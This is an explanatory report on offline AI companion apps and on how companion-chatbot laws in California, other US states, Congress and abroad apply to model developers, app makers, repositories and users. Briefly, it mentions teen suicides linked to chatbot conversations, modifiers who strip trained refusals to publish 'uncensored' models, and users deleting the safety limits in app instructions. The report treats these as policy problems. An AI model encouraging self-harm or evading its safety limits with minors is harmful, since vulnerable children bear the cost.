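# Enforcing Age Limits and Behavior Rules on AI Companion Models That Run on the User's Own Device

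## Companions that run on the user's own device, and who supplies them

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for an ongoing social, emotional or romantic relationship. Well-known companions, such as Character.AI and Replika, are hosted services, meaning the chatbot runs on the provider's servers and the user reaches it over the internet. Since 2025, several US states, including California and New York, have passed laws that set duties for companion providers.

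A companion doesn't strictly need a provider. Some AI developers publish models that anyone can download, run on a phone or laptop, and talk to offline. How far age limits and behavior rules can reach such a chatbot depends a good deal on how the software works and who supplied each part.

Lawmakers acted with hosted services in mind. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who killed himself after months of conversation with one of the service's characters. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI over his suicide, which followed long exchanges with ChatGPT. California's legislature passed its companion law, SB 243, within weeks of the second suit. Both suits were against companies that controlled the accounts, logs and servers.

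### What a local companion is made of

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets their values. To produce a reply, a program uses the weights to compute the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the user's text, adds it to the text, and repeats. The provider of a hosted service usually keeps the weights on machines it controls. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, which lets people run the model on their own computers (Stanford HAI, *What is an Open-Weight Model?*).

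To use the downloaded file as a companion, the user also needs a runner app, a program that loads the file and provides a chat window. PocketPal AI is a free runner app for iPhone and Android. It runs models in GGUF, a common format for compressed models, using an open-source engine called llama.cpp.

The next component is the character description, ordinary text that sets the persona the model plays. Luker's *Character Card Basics*, a guide for users of a roleplay chat program, lists the usual fields: a name, a description with backstory, a personality summary, a first message, and a scenario that sets out the relationship between the character and the user. A user who wants the character to be their girlfriend can write that into the scenario.

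The app has to provide the companion's memory, because the model's weights don't change while the user chats and the model itself retains nothing from one session to the next. The app saves the conversation on the device and, at every turn, builds a new input from the character description, any saved information about the user, the recent messages and the new one. The model then continues that text. PocketPal AI keeps the chat history in a database on the phone. Layla, a paid app that comes with ready-made characters, adds a long-term memory that each character can draw on.

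On a local device, a companion differs from a general-purpose assistant mostly in having a page of text and a chat log. The user can edit both, copy them to another phone, or use them with a different model.

### Whether it fits on a phone

The main constraint is working memory, because the device has to hold the weights there while the model runs. The size is easy to estimate:

memory in bytes ≈ number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

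Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits each. At that size, a model with 4 billion parameters needs 8 GB of memory, which is too much for almost any phone. Quantization, which rounds each weight to a coarser scale, can reduce the weights to 4 bits each, so the same model needs about 2 GB.

Real figures are somewhat higher. *Gemma 3 Memory Requirements*, from University of Virginia Research Computing, puts the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 at 2.4 GB when compressed to 4 bits. The context, which is the text the model can take into account at once, needs another 0.4 GB for about 4,000 tokens, 2.9 GB for 32,000, and 11.6 GB for 128,000. This matters more for a companion than for a recipe assistant because the history of the relationship keeps growing. The character description also takes up context. The documentation for SillyTavern, a popular program for character chat,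 gives the example of a 1,000-token character, which fills about half the context of a model limited to 2,048 tokens. A companion on a phone therefore works from a fairly short context plus saved notes.

The formula's estimate can also be too low or too high because of how a model is designed. Google lists the E4B version of Gemma 4, its current open-weight family, at 4.5 GB for 4 bits, because the "4B" in the name leaves out large lookup tables. A mobile format that takes some layers down to 2 bits shrinks the same model to 2.5 GB and its smaller sibling E2B to about 1 GB. Such coarse rounding would normally damage a model. Google's *Gemma 4 QAT models* describes simulating the rounding during training so that the model learns to compensate for it.

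PrismML, a startup that sells very small models, says in *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (July 2026) that an app on a 12 GB iPhone has about 6 GB of memory to work with. That looks slightly low, since two 9-billion-parameter models peaked at 6.9 GB and still ran on an iPhone 17 Pro, also a 12 GB phone, in tests reported in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence at pocket scale* (August 2026). Of the 41 compressed models compared, 33 ran on the phone. LFM2.5-2.6B, one of the two top scorers, processed a 1,024-token prompt and wrote a 256-token reply (perhaps 190 words) in 8 seconds, using 2.3 GB. The 9-billion-parameter models took more than 25 seconds to do the same. Liquid AI, which makes LFM2.5-2.6B, ran the speed tests, though Artificial Analysis checked its method.

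An earlier study, *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (Ehsani, Giamattei and colleagues, 2026), had less favorable results. The researchers ran eight models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on a Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra. All eight worked, but the researchers judged only those up to about 3 billion parameters fast enough for live conversation. The 8- and 9-billion-parameter models took well over 10 seconds for a reply of at most 100 tokens. The largest used more than 300 joules per reply, so a couple of hundred replies would drain the phone's full battery, which holds about 70,000 joules. The study probably understates achievable speed, since it used models from 2023 to early 2025 and only the phone's main processor. It also probably overstates battery life in a long relationship chat, because the task was a single short summary and the researchers expect multi-turn dialogue to use more energy.

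In the preliminary tests, the same models failed to run reliably on mid-range and cheap phones. *Consumer Inference Systems*, where Artificial Analysis publishes the continuing results, covers two phones, both with 12 GB of memory, so those figures also describe the top of the market. A teenager with an older phone might be limited to a model like Gemma 4 E2B, or might use a laptop, where memory is less of a problem.

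The limit on the size of model a phone can run is rising quickly. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from August, puts it at roughly 4 billion parameters at 4 bits for flagship phones. PrismML had already compressed a 27-billion-parameter model, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B, to 1.125 bits per weight. The formula gives a size of 3.8 GB, and the company reports 3.9. According to Quartz's *PrismML says it compressed a 27-billion-parameter model from 54GB to under 4GB*, the compressed model runs at 11 tokens per second on an iPhone 17 Pro, which is roughly twice as fast as people read. On PrismML's own tests, compression lowered the model's instruction-following score from 78.4 to 65.8, and staying in character is largely a matter of following instructions.

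These tests show that a recent high-end phone can run a model that converses fluently without a server, and that the hardware needed for this is getting cheaper. None of them measures how well a small model sustains a persona over weeks.

### Who supplies the parts

Alibaba trained the model in that last example, PrismML compressed it, and a user might run it in an app from another company altogether. Most local companions have a chain of suppliers like this:

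| Link | What it contributes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the model and publishes the weights | Google, Alibaba |
| Modifier | Trains the weights further and publishes the result, called a fine-tune | Companies, hobbyists |
| Repackager | Compresses or converts the model so that it runs on ordinary hardware | PrismML |
| Repository | Stores the files and offers them for download | Hugging Face, Kaggle |
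| Runner app maker | Writes the program that loads the file | The developer of PocketPal AI |
| App store | Reviews and distributes the app | Apple's App Store, Google Play |
| Operating system maker | Controls what the device will install and run | Apple, Google |
| User | Picks the model, writes or downloads the character | |

A model can skip some of these links, and one company can fill several. Apple ships its own model of about 3 billion parameters with recent iPhones and lets app developers build on it, so for an app that uses it, Apple is the model developer, the store and the operating system maker. A modifier may be an anonymous account. Some modifiers deliberately remove a model's trained tendency to refuse certain requests and publish the result as an uncensored model. Repackaged copies come from the original laboratories or from third parties, "with varying levels of transparency",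 according to Artificial Analysis.

Hardly anyone in the supply chain needs to know what the others are doing. Google doesn't learn that someone is using a particular copy of Gemma as a romantic partner. The maker of an app that runs models doesn't choose which model file the user loads. Hugging Face can count downloads, but it can't tell from a download whether the file is used for research or as a companion.

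### What a host can do that these suppliers can't

OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own servers and also publishes the open-weight gpt-oss models, so what it says about open weights is useful here. The *gpt oss model card* states that once the weights are released, determined attackers could retrain them to get around refusals, and OpenAI could then neither add protections nor revoke access. It also says that some businesses will have to build extra safeguards to match those around OpenAI's hosted products. A downloaded copy includes whatever caution OpenAI trained into the weights but not the monitoring around ChatGPT.

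NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, also concluded in a report on open weights that developers who publish them can't withdraw access, moderate use or see what users do. Taking a model off Hugging Face doesn't delete the copies people already have, and they can share those in other ways. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing network in which users' computers send pieces of a file to each other, so there is no central site to remove it from.

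For a companion, the difference comes to this:

| A hosted provider can | With a model already on the device |
|---|---|
| Tie conversations to an account and ask the account holder's age | The app may need no account |
| Read the messages, live or afterwards | The messages can stay on the phone |
| Check a reply and replace it before the user sees it | The reply goes straight to the screen, unless the app itself contains a filter |
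| Change the model or its instructions for everyone overnight | The file stays as it was on the day of the download |
| Suspend a user or close the service | The companion keeps working even if every supplier has gone out of business |

The right-hand column describes the pure case, and a company that sells a finished app falls somewhere in between. It could add a sign-in screen or a filter, and it can send updates through the store, though users can decline them. It may also run servers. Layla's maker advertises that no information leaves the device, but the app also has a cloud option, and according to the privacy section of its App Store page, the developer may collect user content that isn't linked to the user's identity.

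### Three ways for a 15-year-old to get one

Take a 15-year-old in California with a recent phone, who wants a companion that nobody else can see.

In case 1, the teenager buys a packaged companion app from the store. Layla costs $19.99 on the App Store, which rates it 4+, and its maker recommends a phone with at least 8 GB of memory. The buyer picks or creates a personality to talk to. The app is about 300 MB, and it downloads a separate model of about 4 GB when it first starts. The user can later load a different model. The seller is identifiable as Layla Network Pty Ltd, which markets the product as a personal AI with characters and memory. The listing shows only 33 ratings, a weak sign that the audience on iPhones is small.

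In case 2, the teenager installs a general-purpose runner app and gets the model separately. With PocketPal AI this is free and takes a few taps. The user searches Hugging Face from inside the app, chooses a version of a model that fits the phone, and loads it. The App Store lists PocketPal AI under Productivity. The app has a "Roleplay" character type, with fields for the setting and the AI's role, and a marketplace for characters made by other people, so its developer has plainly thought about personas. But the user, not the developer, combines an imported model with a home-made girlfriend character.

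In case 3, the user installs the companion without an app store. *Download a model and run the app*, a tutorial from the chip designer Arm, shows how to do this on Android. The user switches the phone to developer mode, connects it to a computer by USB cable, installs a chat app from the programming tool Android Studio, and taps a button to import a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model from the downloads folder. PocketPal AI's source code is public under a permissive license, so the same person could change anything in that app and build it instead. Its basic chat would work without connecting to the developer's servers. A laptop is easier, since most laptops let their owners install programs from anywhere. These methods take more patience than case 1 and probably require a computer, but a determined 15-year-old could learn the necessary skills from a tutorial.

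## Who the chatbot laws hold responsible when there is no host

Companion chatbot laws in California, New York, Idaho and Nebraska place their duties on the "operator." The definition of that word determines whether anyone between the laboratory that trained the model and the 15-year-old who talks to it has any duties. The definitions clearly cover a company that sells a finished companion app, even if the app never contacts a server. Coverage is doubtful when the user supplies the model, and the definitions may cover nobody when the user also installs the software without help. No court or regulator appears to have applied any of them to a downloaded model, so the doubtful cases can be judged only by the wording of the laws.

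### California's two definitions of an operator

SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", such as by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. It defines an operator as someone who makes a "companion chatbot platform" available to a user in California. The bill text in AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, defines such a platform as one "that allows a user to engage with companion chatbots", which does not explain the word "platform" itself.

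The statute's three exclusions cover bots used only for business purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance; game characters that can't talk about much besides the game; and voice-controlled speakers that don't form relationships. None of them mentions open weights or offline use. The productivity exclusion depends on what the bot is "used only for", so PocketPal AI's place in the App Store's Productivity category wouldn't be enough to exclude it if people use it for romance.

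SB 1119, or Adam's Law, which Newsom signed on September 10, 2026, keeps that definition of a companion chatbot but drops the platform from its definition of an operator. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), defines an operator as "a person who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in the state". It excludes colleges that provide a chatbot only for education and employers that provide one only to their staff, but not small developers or people who publish open-weight models. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue can skip the independent audits until 2032, but the other duties apply to operators of any size. A hobbyist who gives away a companion app and admits teenagers must produce a written risk assessment, just as a large company must.

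Most of the duties start on July 1, 2027, and most apply only to operators that allow children to use their chatbots. Operators that don't allow children mainly have to check users' ages and publish a description of how they do so.

Legislators also deleted SB 243's duties toward known minors, such as the reminder every three hours to take a break. The replacement duties have a delayed start date but the deletion does not, so California may have neither set of duties in the first half of 2027. SB 243 still requires whoever makes the platform available to have a suicide-prevention protocol, so both definitions matter.

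Both definitions fit case 1, the packaged companion app, because Layla's maker sells a finished companion and neither definition depends on where the computation happens. But the user can replace the model. SB 1119 requires a new risk assessment when an operator releases an update that materially changes the chatbot, and a user's own swap isn't an update from the operator. However, the assessment has to cover the chatbot's design and configuration, and the option to load another model is part of the design. A prosecutor could argue that Layla's maker should have considered what a teenager might load.

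The missing word "platform" matters more in case 2, the runner app with an imported model. Under SB 243, PocketPal AI, with its character features, looks much like a platform that lets people engage with companion chatbots. SB 1119 covers its developer only if the developer makes a chatbot available, and the user gets the model separately. The developer could compare the app to a media player, whose maker doesn't supply the films. A prosecutor could answer that the Hugging Face search, the character fields and the marketplace together put a working companion a few taps away, and that this amounts to making one available. The prosecutor's argument seems stronger against PocketPal AI than against a plain runner app with no character features. Either way, by dropping "platform", the legislature may have made it harder to apply the law to runner apps.

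Some of SB 1119's duties suggest that its drafters had a host in mind. The daily time limit applies to chatbots "under the operator's control", and an operator has to preserve certain conversations and keep the child's account open while it holds them. The developer of a runner app may not control any chatbot or hold any conversations. A defendant would use this to argue that such a developer can't be an operator. But the definition of an operator doesn't require control, so a court could just as well conclude that the developer is an operator that isn't complying.

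### Whether a file of weights is a chatbot

Google publishes Gemma, which a teenager can set up to act as a girlfriend. Whether Google has then made a companion chatbot available depends on whether a model file counts as a chatbot.

The argument that a weight file isn't a companion chatbot starts with the words "system" and "interface". A weight file has no interface, and it doesn't include the chat log and character description that would let it sustain a relationship. *SB 1119* (2026), a staff analysis of the bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a model as a trained neural network "embedded in a GenAI system" (GenAI means generative AI), which makes the model a component. On this reading, the user assembles the system on their own phone.

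The opposing argument relies on the words "capable of" in the definition, which doesn't require anyone to market or intend a system as a companion. The committee's staff wrote that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini can also qualify. An open-weight model that its developer has trained to hold a conversation can do the same things once it is running. Runner apps are free and interchangeable, so a court might decide that the model's lack of an interface doesn't matter.

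For an ordinary general-purpose model, the narrower reading seems better. ChatGPT and Gemini are finished services with an interface and, often, memory, so the staff's remark doesn't settle the status of a model file on its own. The broader reading would also make almost anyone who posts a conversational model an operator, including researchers who never thought about companionship. But the distinction between a service and a file can disappear when a developer packages the model with an interface. Llamafile, a format from Mozilla, does this by combining the weights and the engine in one program that opens a chat window when the user runs it.

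### Modifiers, repositories and stores

The other suppliers differ in how much they add. A repackager who compresses a model adds no interface or persona, and has the weakest connection to any companion. A modifier can add much more. Suppose someone trains a model to act as a devoted girlfriend, advertises it as one, and includes a ready-made character description. The modifier has then supplied the purpose and the personality, and the user needs only a generic runner app. If any supplier of bare weights counts as an operator in California, this one should. A modifier who only removes refusals and says nothing about companionship falls somewhere between the two.

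A repository such as Hugging Face makes files available in the everyday sense. If those files are chatbots, the California definition doesn't distinguish hosting them from offering them, for either repositories or app stores. Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act (Idaho Legislature, 2026) partly addresses this by providing that app stores and search engines don't become operators "solely because they provide access" to a chatbot. The exclusion doesn't list model repositories. This may mean that repositories can still count as operators, since legislators who wanted to protect them could have added them. Or the exclusion may only make explicit that "makes available" already meant offering the service as one's own, in which case repositories aren't operators either.

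Repositories also have a federal defense in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects platforms from liability for content that third parties provide. Public Knowledge, a digital rights group, says in *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* that Section 230 doesn't cover what a chatbot generates, but acknowledges that others disagree. A repository can claim protection more easily because it stores a file that someone else uploaded and generates nothing itself.

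The remaining case, case 3, is software from outside the app store. A teenager who follows Arm's tutorial, or builds PocketPal AI from its public source code, has made a companion available only to themselves. The California definition seems to describe two people, one who provides the companion and one who uses it, so a teenager who uses it alone is almost certainly not an operator. Someone who posts a finished version on a website for strangers is an operator under the definition's plain words, even if they charge nothing.

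### New York, Connecticut and the other states

Twelve states had passed companion laws by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027. More may follow, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states for the year. The twelve laws fall into two groups by the kind of bot they cover.

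| Kind of bot | States | Effect on a local companion |
|---|---|---|
| One with human-like features that sustains a relationship | California, Georgia, Hawaii, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island, Washington | An app that adds memory and a persona comes much closer to the definition than a model file does |
| Any that simulates human conversation | Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska | A general-purpose chat app can qualify without any romantic feature |

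New York's law, the earliest, defines a companion slightly more narrowly than California's SB 243. *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2025) explains that New York's definition refers to a bot's ability to retain a user's history and start unprompted exchanges, while SB 243's does not. Because both abilities belong to the app, New York's wording makes it harder to treat a weight file as a companion, while Layla's long-term memory counts toward coverage.

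Operators don't always have heightened duties toward minors. New York and Rhode Island impose none, and Tobey and colleagues found that in most of the other states these duties start only when the provider knows or has reason to know that the user is a minor. The developer of a runner app with no accounts and no access to messages usually won't know this. Ignorance gives less protection in Colorado and Georgia, which require commercially reasonable efforts to estimate age, though Georgia requires them only in proportion to the risk that a user reaches sexually explicit features.

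The Idaho Legislature's *Conversational AI Safety Act* also limits an operator's disclosure duty toward minors to "minor account holders". The bill the Legislature started from covers any "computer program" open to the public that mainly simulates conversation, which is broad enough to include an offline app. But it defines an account holder as someone with "an account or profile". An app with no sign-in has no account holders, unless a name and preferences saved on the phone count as a profile. A developer could therefore avoid Idaho's rules for minors by never asking who the user is.

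Connecticut has the strictest test. Its law bars anyone from offering a companion to a minor if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions, and it lists more of these than other states do. A 2025 California bill, AB 1064, would have allowed companions for minors only if they were "not foreseeably capable" of harms such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom vetoed it, warning that it could lead to a total ban on minors' use of such products. Under most state laws, a provider can point to the reasonable measures it took. In Connecticut, those measures help only if they make the harmful behavior unforeseeable, which seems hard to achieve for software that accepts any model file. Layla's maker would have to argue that it couldn't foresee a teenager loading an uncensored model, even though the app offers that option.

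Whether Connecticut's law covers a developer that only publishes weights depends on the word "offer". A general-purpose model is certainly capable of harmful conversation after someone has retrained it, and probably before. Posting the file publicly might count as offering it to minors, or "offer" might require something that minors can use as a companion when they receive it. The second interpretation makes more sense, since under the first almost no capable open-weight model would be lawful to post.

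### The GUARD Act and the bills in Congress

The GUARD Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, has the clearest wording on offline software of any federal bill. Hawley's substitute text, the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), defines a chatbot as any "interactive computer service or software application" that takes open-ended input and produces responses that aren't fully predetermined. An app that never goes online is plainly a software application. The bill's duties apply to anyone who makes a chatbot "publicly available to end consumers", with no exception for free or small projects.

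The strictest duties concern a narrower category, the AI companion, which is a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship and either shows affection, engages with the user's emotional disclosures, or keeps up a persona that presents itself as a character or social being. Whoever offers one must require a user account, verify that the account holder is an adult, and block minors. Layla, whose selling point is that nothing leaves the device, would need to add accounts. PocketPal AI raises the same question as in California, because an app without a model generates no responses. The argument that the bill doesn't cover a bare weight file is even stronger, since a file that needs another program to open it isn't an application in any usual sense.

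Each violation of the account and age rules would carry a penalty of up to $250,000. The bill would also make it a crime, with fines of up to $250,000, to make a chatbot publicly available while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or induces them to suicide, self-harm or violence. These crimes would cover all chatbots, not only companions.

The obvious test case is the publisher of an uncensored model. A prosecutor could argue that the publisher deliberately removed the refusals, posted the model for anyone to download, and ignored the likely consequence. The publisher could reply that a weight file isn't an application, and that the bill requires disregard "for the fact that" the chatbot does these things to minors, so the prosecutor needs evidence of such conversations, which are on other people's phones. A repository would face more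 legal risk under the bill than under state law, because Section 230 doesn't limit federal criminal statutes.

Reason Foundation's *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights* describes a version that also made it a crime to design or develop such a chatbot, with penalties of $100,000. The substitute text leaves out designing and developing, so it doesn't cover a laboratory that trains a model and keeps it private. A laboratory that publishes its model still has to rely on the argument about files and applications. The Attorney General couldn't settle that argument by extending the bill to model developers, because the substitute forbids regulations that impose requirements it doesn't expressly authorize.

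The EFF, a digital rights organization that opposes the bill, accepts that lawmakers have narrowed it but considers the definition of "AI companion" unclear. A customer service bot that responds kindly to a frustrated caller might qualify. The EFF expects small developers facing $250,000 penalties to block young users or drop conversational features rather than risk a violation. That prediction is plausible for app makers that regulators can identify and locate.

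The GUARD Act is still a bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously, which made it available for a vote in the full Senate, according to Duball's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*. On June 29, 2026, the House passed a separate package of children's online safety measures by a large majority. The package's future is unclear because it differs from the Senate's versions, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). In August a Senate committee advanced four measures, some of them about chatbots. Several senators have called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

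Federal legislation could also determine whether the state definitions matter. The GUARD Act would leave in place any state law that protects users at least as well. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a broader draft under negotiation in the Senate would override state AI laws, create a duty of care for AI companies, and let the government block unsafe models.

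### Publishers who are anonymous or abroad

California's definitions depend on where the user is, so they cover foreign suppliers as well as local ones. Alibaba is Chinese, and Layla Network Pty Ltd has a form of company name common in Australia. Enforcing the law against foreign suppliers is harder. A California court needs jurisdiction over the defendant, which is easier to establish against a company that sells to Californians through Apple's store than against someone who posts a free file for the whole world. The state then has to collect the penalty in another country. The GUARD Act would bar companies from hiring age-verification contractors from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, but it has no similar rule for chatbots from those countries.

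Anonymity is a bigger obstacle to enforcement than distance. Investigators can demand account records from a repository, but the records may lead only to a throwaway email address. Even if investigators identify the publisher, penalties under SB 1119 are hard to calculate, because the law sets them per affected child, at up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, and nobody has a count of the children who used a downloaded model. A child or parent can sue only for actual harm. Enforcement will probably shift to businesses in the supply chain that can be located, often the repository or the store, whose status as an operator is among the least certain.

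### Rules outside the United States

According to a recital in the EU's AI Act of 2024, a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds components such as a user interface. The provider of a system meant to interact with people must make sure users know it is an AI. That duty applies whether or not the system runs on a server, and the Act's exemption for free and open-source systems doesn't remove it. It therefore covers a packaged companion app but not a bare weight file, although developers of general-purpose models have separate duties. The Act sets no minimum age for companions.

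The UK's Online Safety Act, as Parliament passed it in 2023, regulates services that people reach over the internet, so it doesn't cover a model running on the user's phone. It might cover a repository where users share model files, but the repository's duties would concern content on the site, not later conversations on someone's device.

Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 also depends on access over the internet, but the online safety regulator's 2024 standard for internet services has a category for platforms that distribute AI models. The standard concerns the most serious material, such as child sexual abuse and pro-terrorist content, and doesn't address a companion's romantic behavior.

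China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so someone who publishes weights but runs no service has a good argument that the measures don't cover them. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China released for comment a draft rule on human-like companions that referred to products as well as services, which would fit an offline app better.

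### The dispute over open-source developers

Legislators could remove much of the uncertainty by stating whether the developer of an open model is responsible. Nebraska's chatbot bill, as introduced, freed a model's developer from liability when a third party's AI system broke the law. A committee changed the bill's definition of an operator, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement*, and legislators then folded the chatbot act into *Legislative Bill 525* (2026), a broader law that the governor signed on April 14.

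Public Knowledge argues for such a shield. Its main target is the AI LEAD Act, a federal proposal from Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin that would let people bring product liability claims for harm from AI. The bill would place most of the burden on developers. Deployers, the parties that put a model to use, would be liable only if they intentionally misused it or substantially modified it in ways the developer hadn't authorized or anticipated. Public Knowledge objects that open-source developers have little control over what others build, and could face strict liability for uses they couldn't foresee, even after giving reasonable warnings. A small team without insurance couldn't absorb a lawsuit the way OpenAI can, so only wealthy companies could afford to develop AI, and many others would stop releasing open models. The American Innovators Network, which opposed SB 1119, similarly told the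 Assembly committee that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on startups.

Public Knowledge would hold deployers responsible instead, particularly those who altered a model in harmful ways. That works well for a hosted service built on Gemma, because there is a company to sue and it has the logs. On a teenager's phone, though, the deployer is the teenager, and whoever altered the model may be anonymous. Under that rule, an injured child in case 2 might be able to sue only the maker of the runner app, and only if a court accepts the broad reading of "makes available". Nobody earlier in the chain would have a legal reason to test how a model treats a child before publishing it.

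The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has written a model state bill with no exemption for open models. Its *Safe AI for Kids Act* defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, trains, distributes, or substantially modifies" a covered chatbot or its underlying model. For a single local companion, that could include Alibaba, PrismML, Hugging Face and an anonymous modifier. Developers and operators would have to pay for injuries even if they took all reasonable care and never dealt with the user. A chatbot would also have to pass a state-overseen safety evaluation before public deployment, and again after any substantive change to its weights.

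Even this bill may still not cover developers who publish only model weights. Its strict liability applies to someone who "makes a covered AI chatbot available", so these developers could raise the same defense as in California. The bill would also mostly affect people who can be identified. Google could respond by no longer publishing conversational models, as Public Knowledge fears, while the copies already on people's devices kept working and anonymous modifiers kept modifying models.

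An exemption written for small open-source teams would also protect Google and Alibaba unless it had a size limit. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that large companies are already lobbying to have state rules written in ways that exempt some of their key products.

A compromise would be to hold responsible anyone who packages or advertises software as a companion, whatever its license. That would cover Layla and a company that publishes a girlfriend fine-tune under its own name, but not the developer of Gemma. It would do little about a teenager who combines a general-purpose model with a home-made character. Whether the original developer should also be liable depends largely on whether anything a developer does before release can still protect a child afterwards. If the caution that developers train into a model is easy to remove, strict liability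 comes close to a ban on publishing capable conversational models. But if that caution lasts, exempting developers would give up a protection that works without a host.

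## Which required behaviors can work without a server

If a court decides that the maker of an offline companion app is an operator, the maker can meet many of the resulting duties without a server. A phone can display a notice, run a timer and dial a helpline without contacting the developer. Problems arise when someone outside the phone has to learn what happened in a chat, or when the user changes the software.

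The table sorts the main duties in SB 1119 (as GovBuddy prints it), SB 243 (in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots*, 2025), and the 2026 version of the GUARD Act from the U.S. Congress. A duty "needs a server" if any data has to leave the device, even a single number.

| Duty | Source | Without a server |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a child safety policy and accept incident reports | SB 1119 | Works |
| Assess the risks of the chatbot as shipped | SB 1119 | Works |
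| Undergo independent audits | SB 1119 | Works |
| Don't sell children's chat data | SB 1119 | Works; an app that collects nothing complies automatically |
| Tell users they are talking to AI | All three | Works, but the user can remove it |
| Keep memory off by default | SB 1119 | Works, but the user can remove it |
| Limit sessions to one hour and days to two | SB 1119 | Works, but the user can remove it |
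| Offer parental controls | SB 1119 | Works on the child's own phone, but the user can remove them |
| Refer users in crisis to a helpline | SB 243, SB 1119 | Works if the app recognizes the crisis, but the user can remove it |
| Prevent simulated romance with a child | SB 1119 | Works imperfectly, and the user can remove it |
| Require a user account | GUARD Act | Works if a profile on the phone counts, but the user can remove it |
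| Repeat age checks | GUARD Act | Needs a server, unless the phone supplies a verified age |
| Notify a parent of an imminent threat | SB 1119 | Needs a server, but a direct helpline connection can replace it |
| Report the yearly number of crisis referrals | SB 243 | Needs a server |
| Preserve conversations that show a risk of self-harm | SB 1119 | Needs a server if the operator must hold them |
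| Assess any model and character the user adds | SB 1119, read broadly | Needs knowledge no one in the chain has |
| Respond when a child dies or is seriously harmed after chats | SB 1119 | Needs knowledge no one in the chain has, though the duty starts only when the operator knows |

The duties at the top are mostly paperwork. An auditor under SB 1119 examines the operator's documents, tests and internal controls, none of which requires a log of conversations. A risk assessment can draw on public benchmarks, though an operator that relies on them alone must justify doing so. One assessment can cover several comparable chatbots, and a hobbyist could run the tests on a laptop. The work is still considerable. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a business coalition led by the state's Chamber of Commerce called the bill's obligations overly prescriptive and burdensome.

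The GUARD Act's account rules are the least suited to offline software. On the day the Act takes effect, a company would have to freeze every existing companion account until its owner proves they are an adult. An app without accounts has nothing to freeze, and copies already on phones would keep working unless the maker had released an update in time and users had installed it.

### Notices, timers and memory

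The app can show the notice about AI in a line of text above the chat window, whatever the model writes, and can repeat it during a long session, as SB 1119 requires for children. The GUARD Act also prohibits a chatbot from claiming to be human when a user asks. A banner doesn't satisfy that rule, because compliance depends on the model's replies.

Switching off memory is also easy, since the developer only has to leave saved notes and earlier chats out of each new input. A teenager can undo this by pasting a summary of yesterday's chat into the character description.

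The app can enforce time limits by tracking use on the phone, but deleting and reinstalling it will often erase the count. The two-hour limit covers only chatbots under one operator's control, so a teenager with both Layla and PocketPal AI could spend two hours a day with each. Hosted services have the same gap.

Under SB 1119, only a parent can change the defaults for memory, notifications and time, and these defaults stay locked if no parent's account is linked to the child's. The law doesn't define an account. A passcode that a parent sets on the child's phone seems to serve the purpose of a linked account, but the app can't verify whether the parent or the child set it. A hosted service may not be able to verify this either, but it can require a second account on a second device.

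### Rules about what the companion says

SB 1119 requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or discouraging the child from talking to an adult. A developer can train these limits into the model's weights or write them into the instructions the app gives the model. If the app lets users edit those instructions, a user can delete the limits.

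A more robust method is to check each reply before the user sees it. Hosted services often do this with a guard model, a separate language model that classifies a message and its reply as safe or unsafe. If the guard finds the reply unsafe, the system replaces it with a fixed refusal. According to *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues, 2026), this takes roughly twice the computing resources of running the chat model alone. The guard also needs the complete reply, so the user can't read along as the model writes.

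Running a guard model alongside a companion model is slow but possible on current phones. *MobileGrail* (2026) describes guard models for AI agents that operate a phone's screen. On an Android phone with a Snapdragon 8 Elite processor, a 2-billion-parameter guard took a median of 4.7 seconds per check and used 3.67 GiB of memory. A 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 needs another 2.4 GB, so the two models together would use about 6.3 GB before counting memory for context. That is close to the limit of what an app can use on a 12 GB iPhone. A smaller guard used 1.10 GiB and took 5.6 seconds. Both guards had to interpret screenshots as well as text, so one that reads only chat might need less computation.

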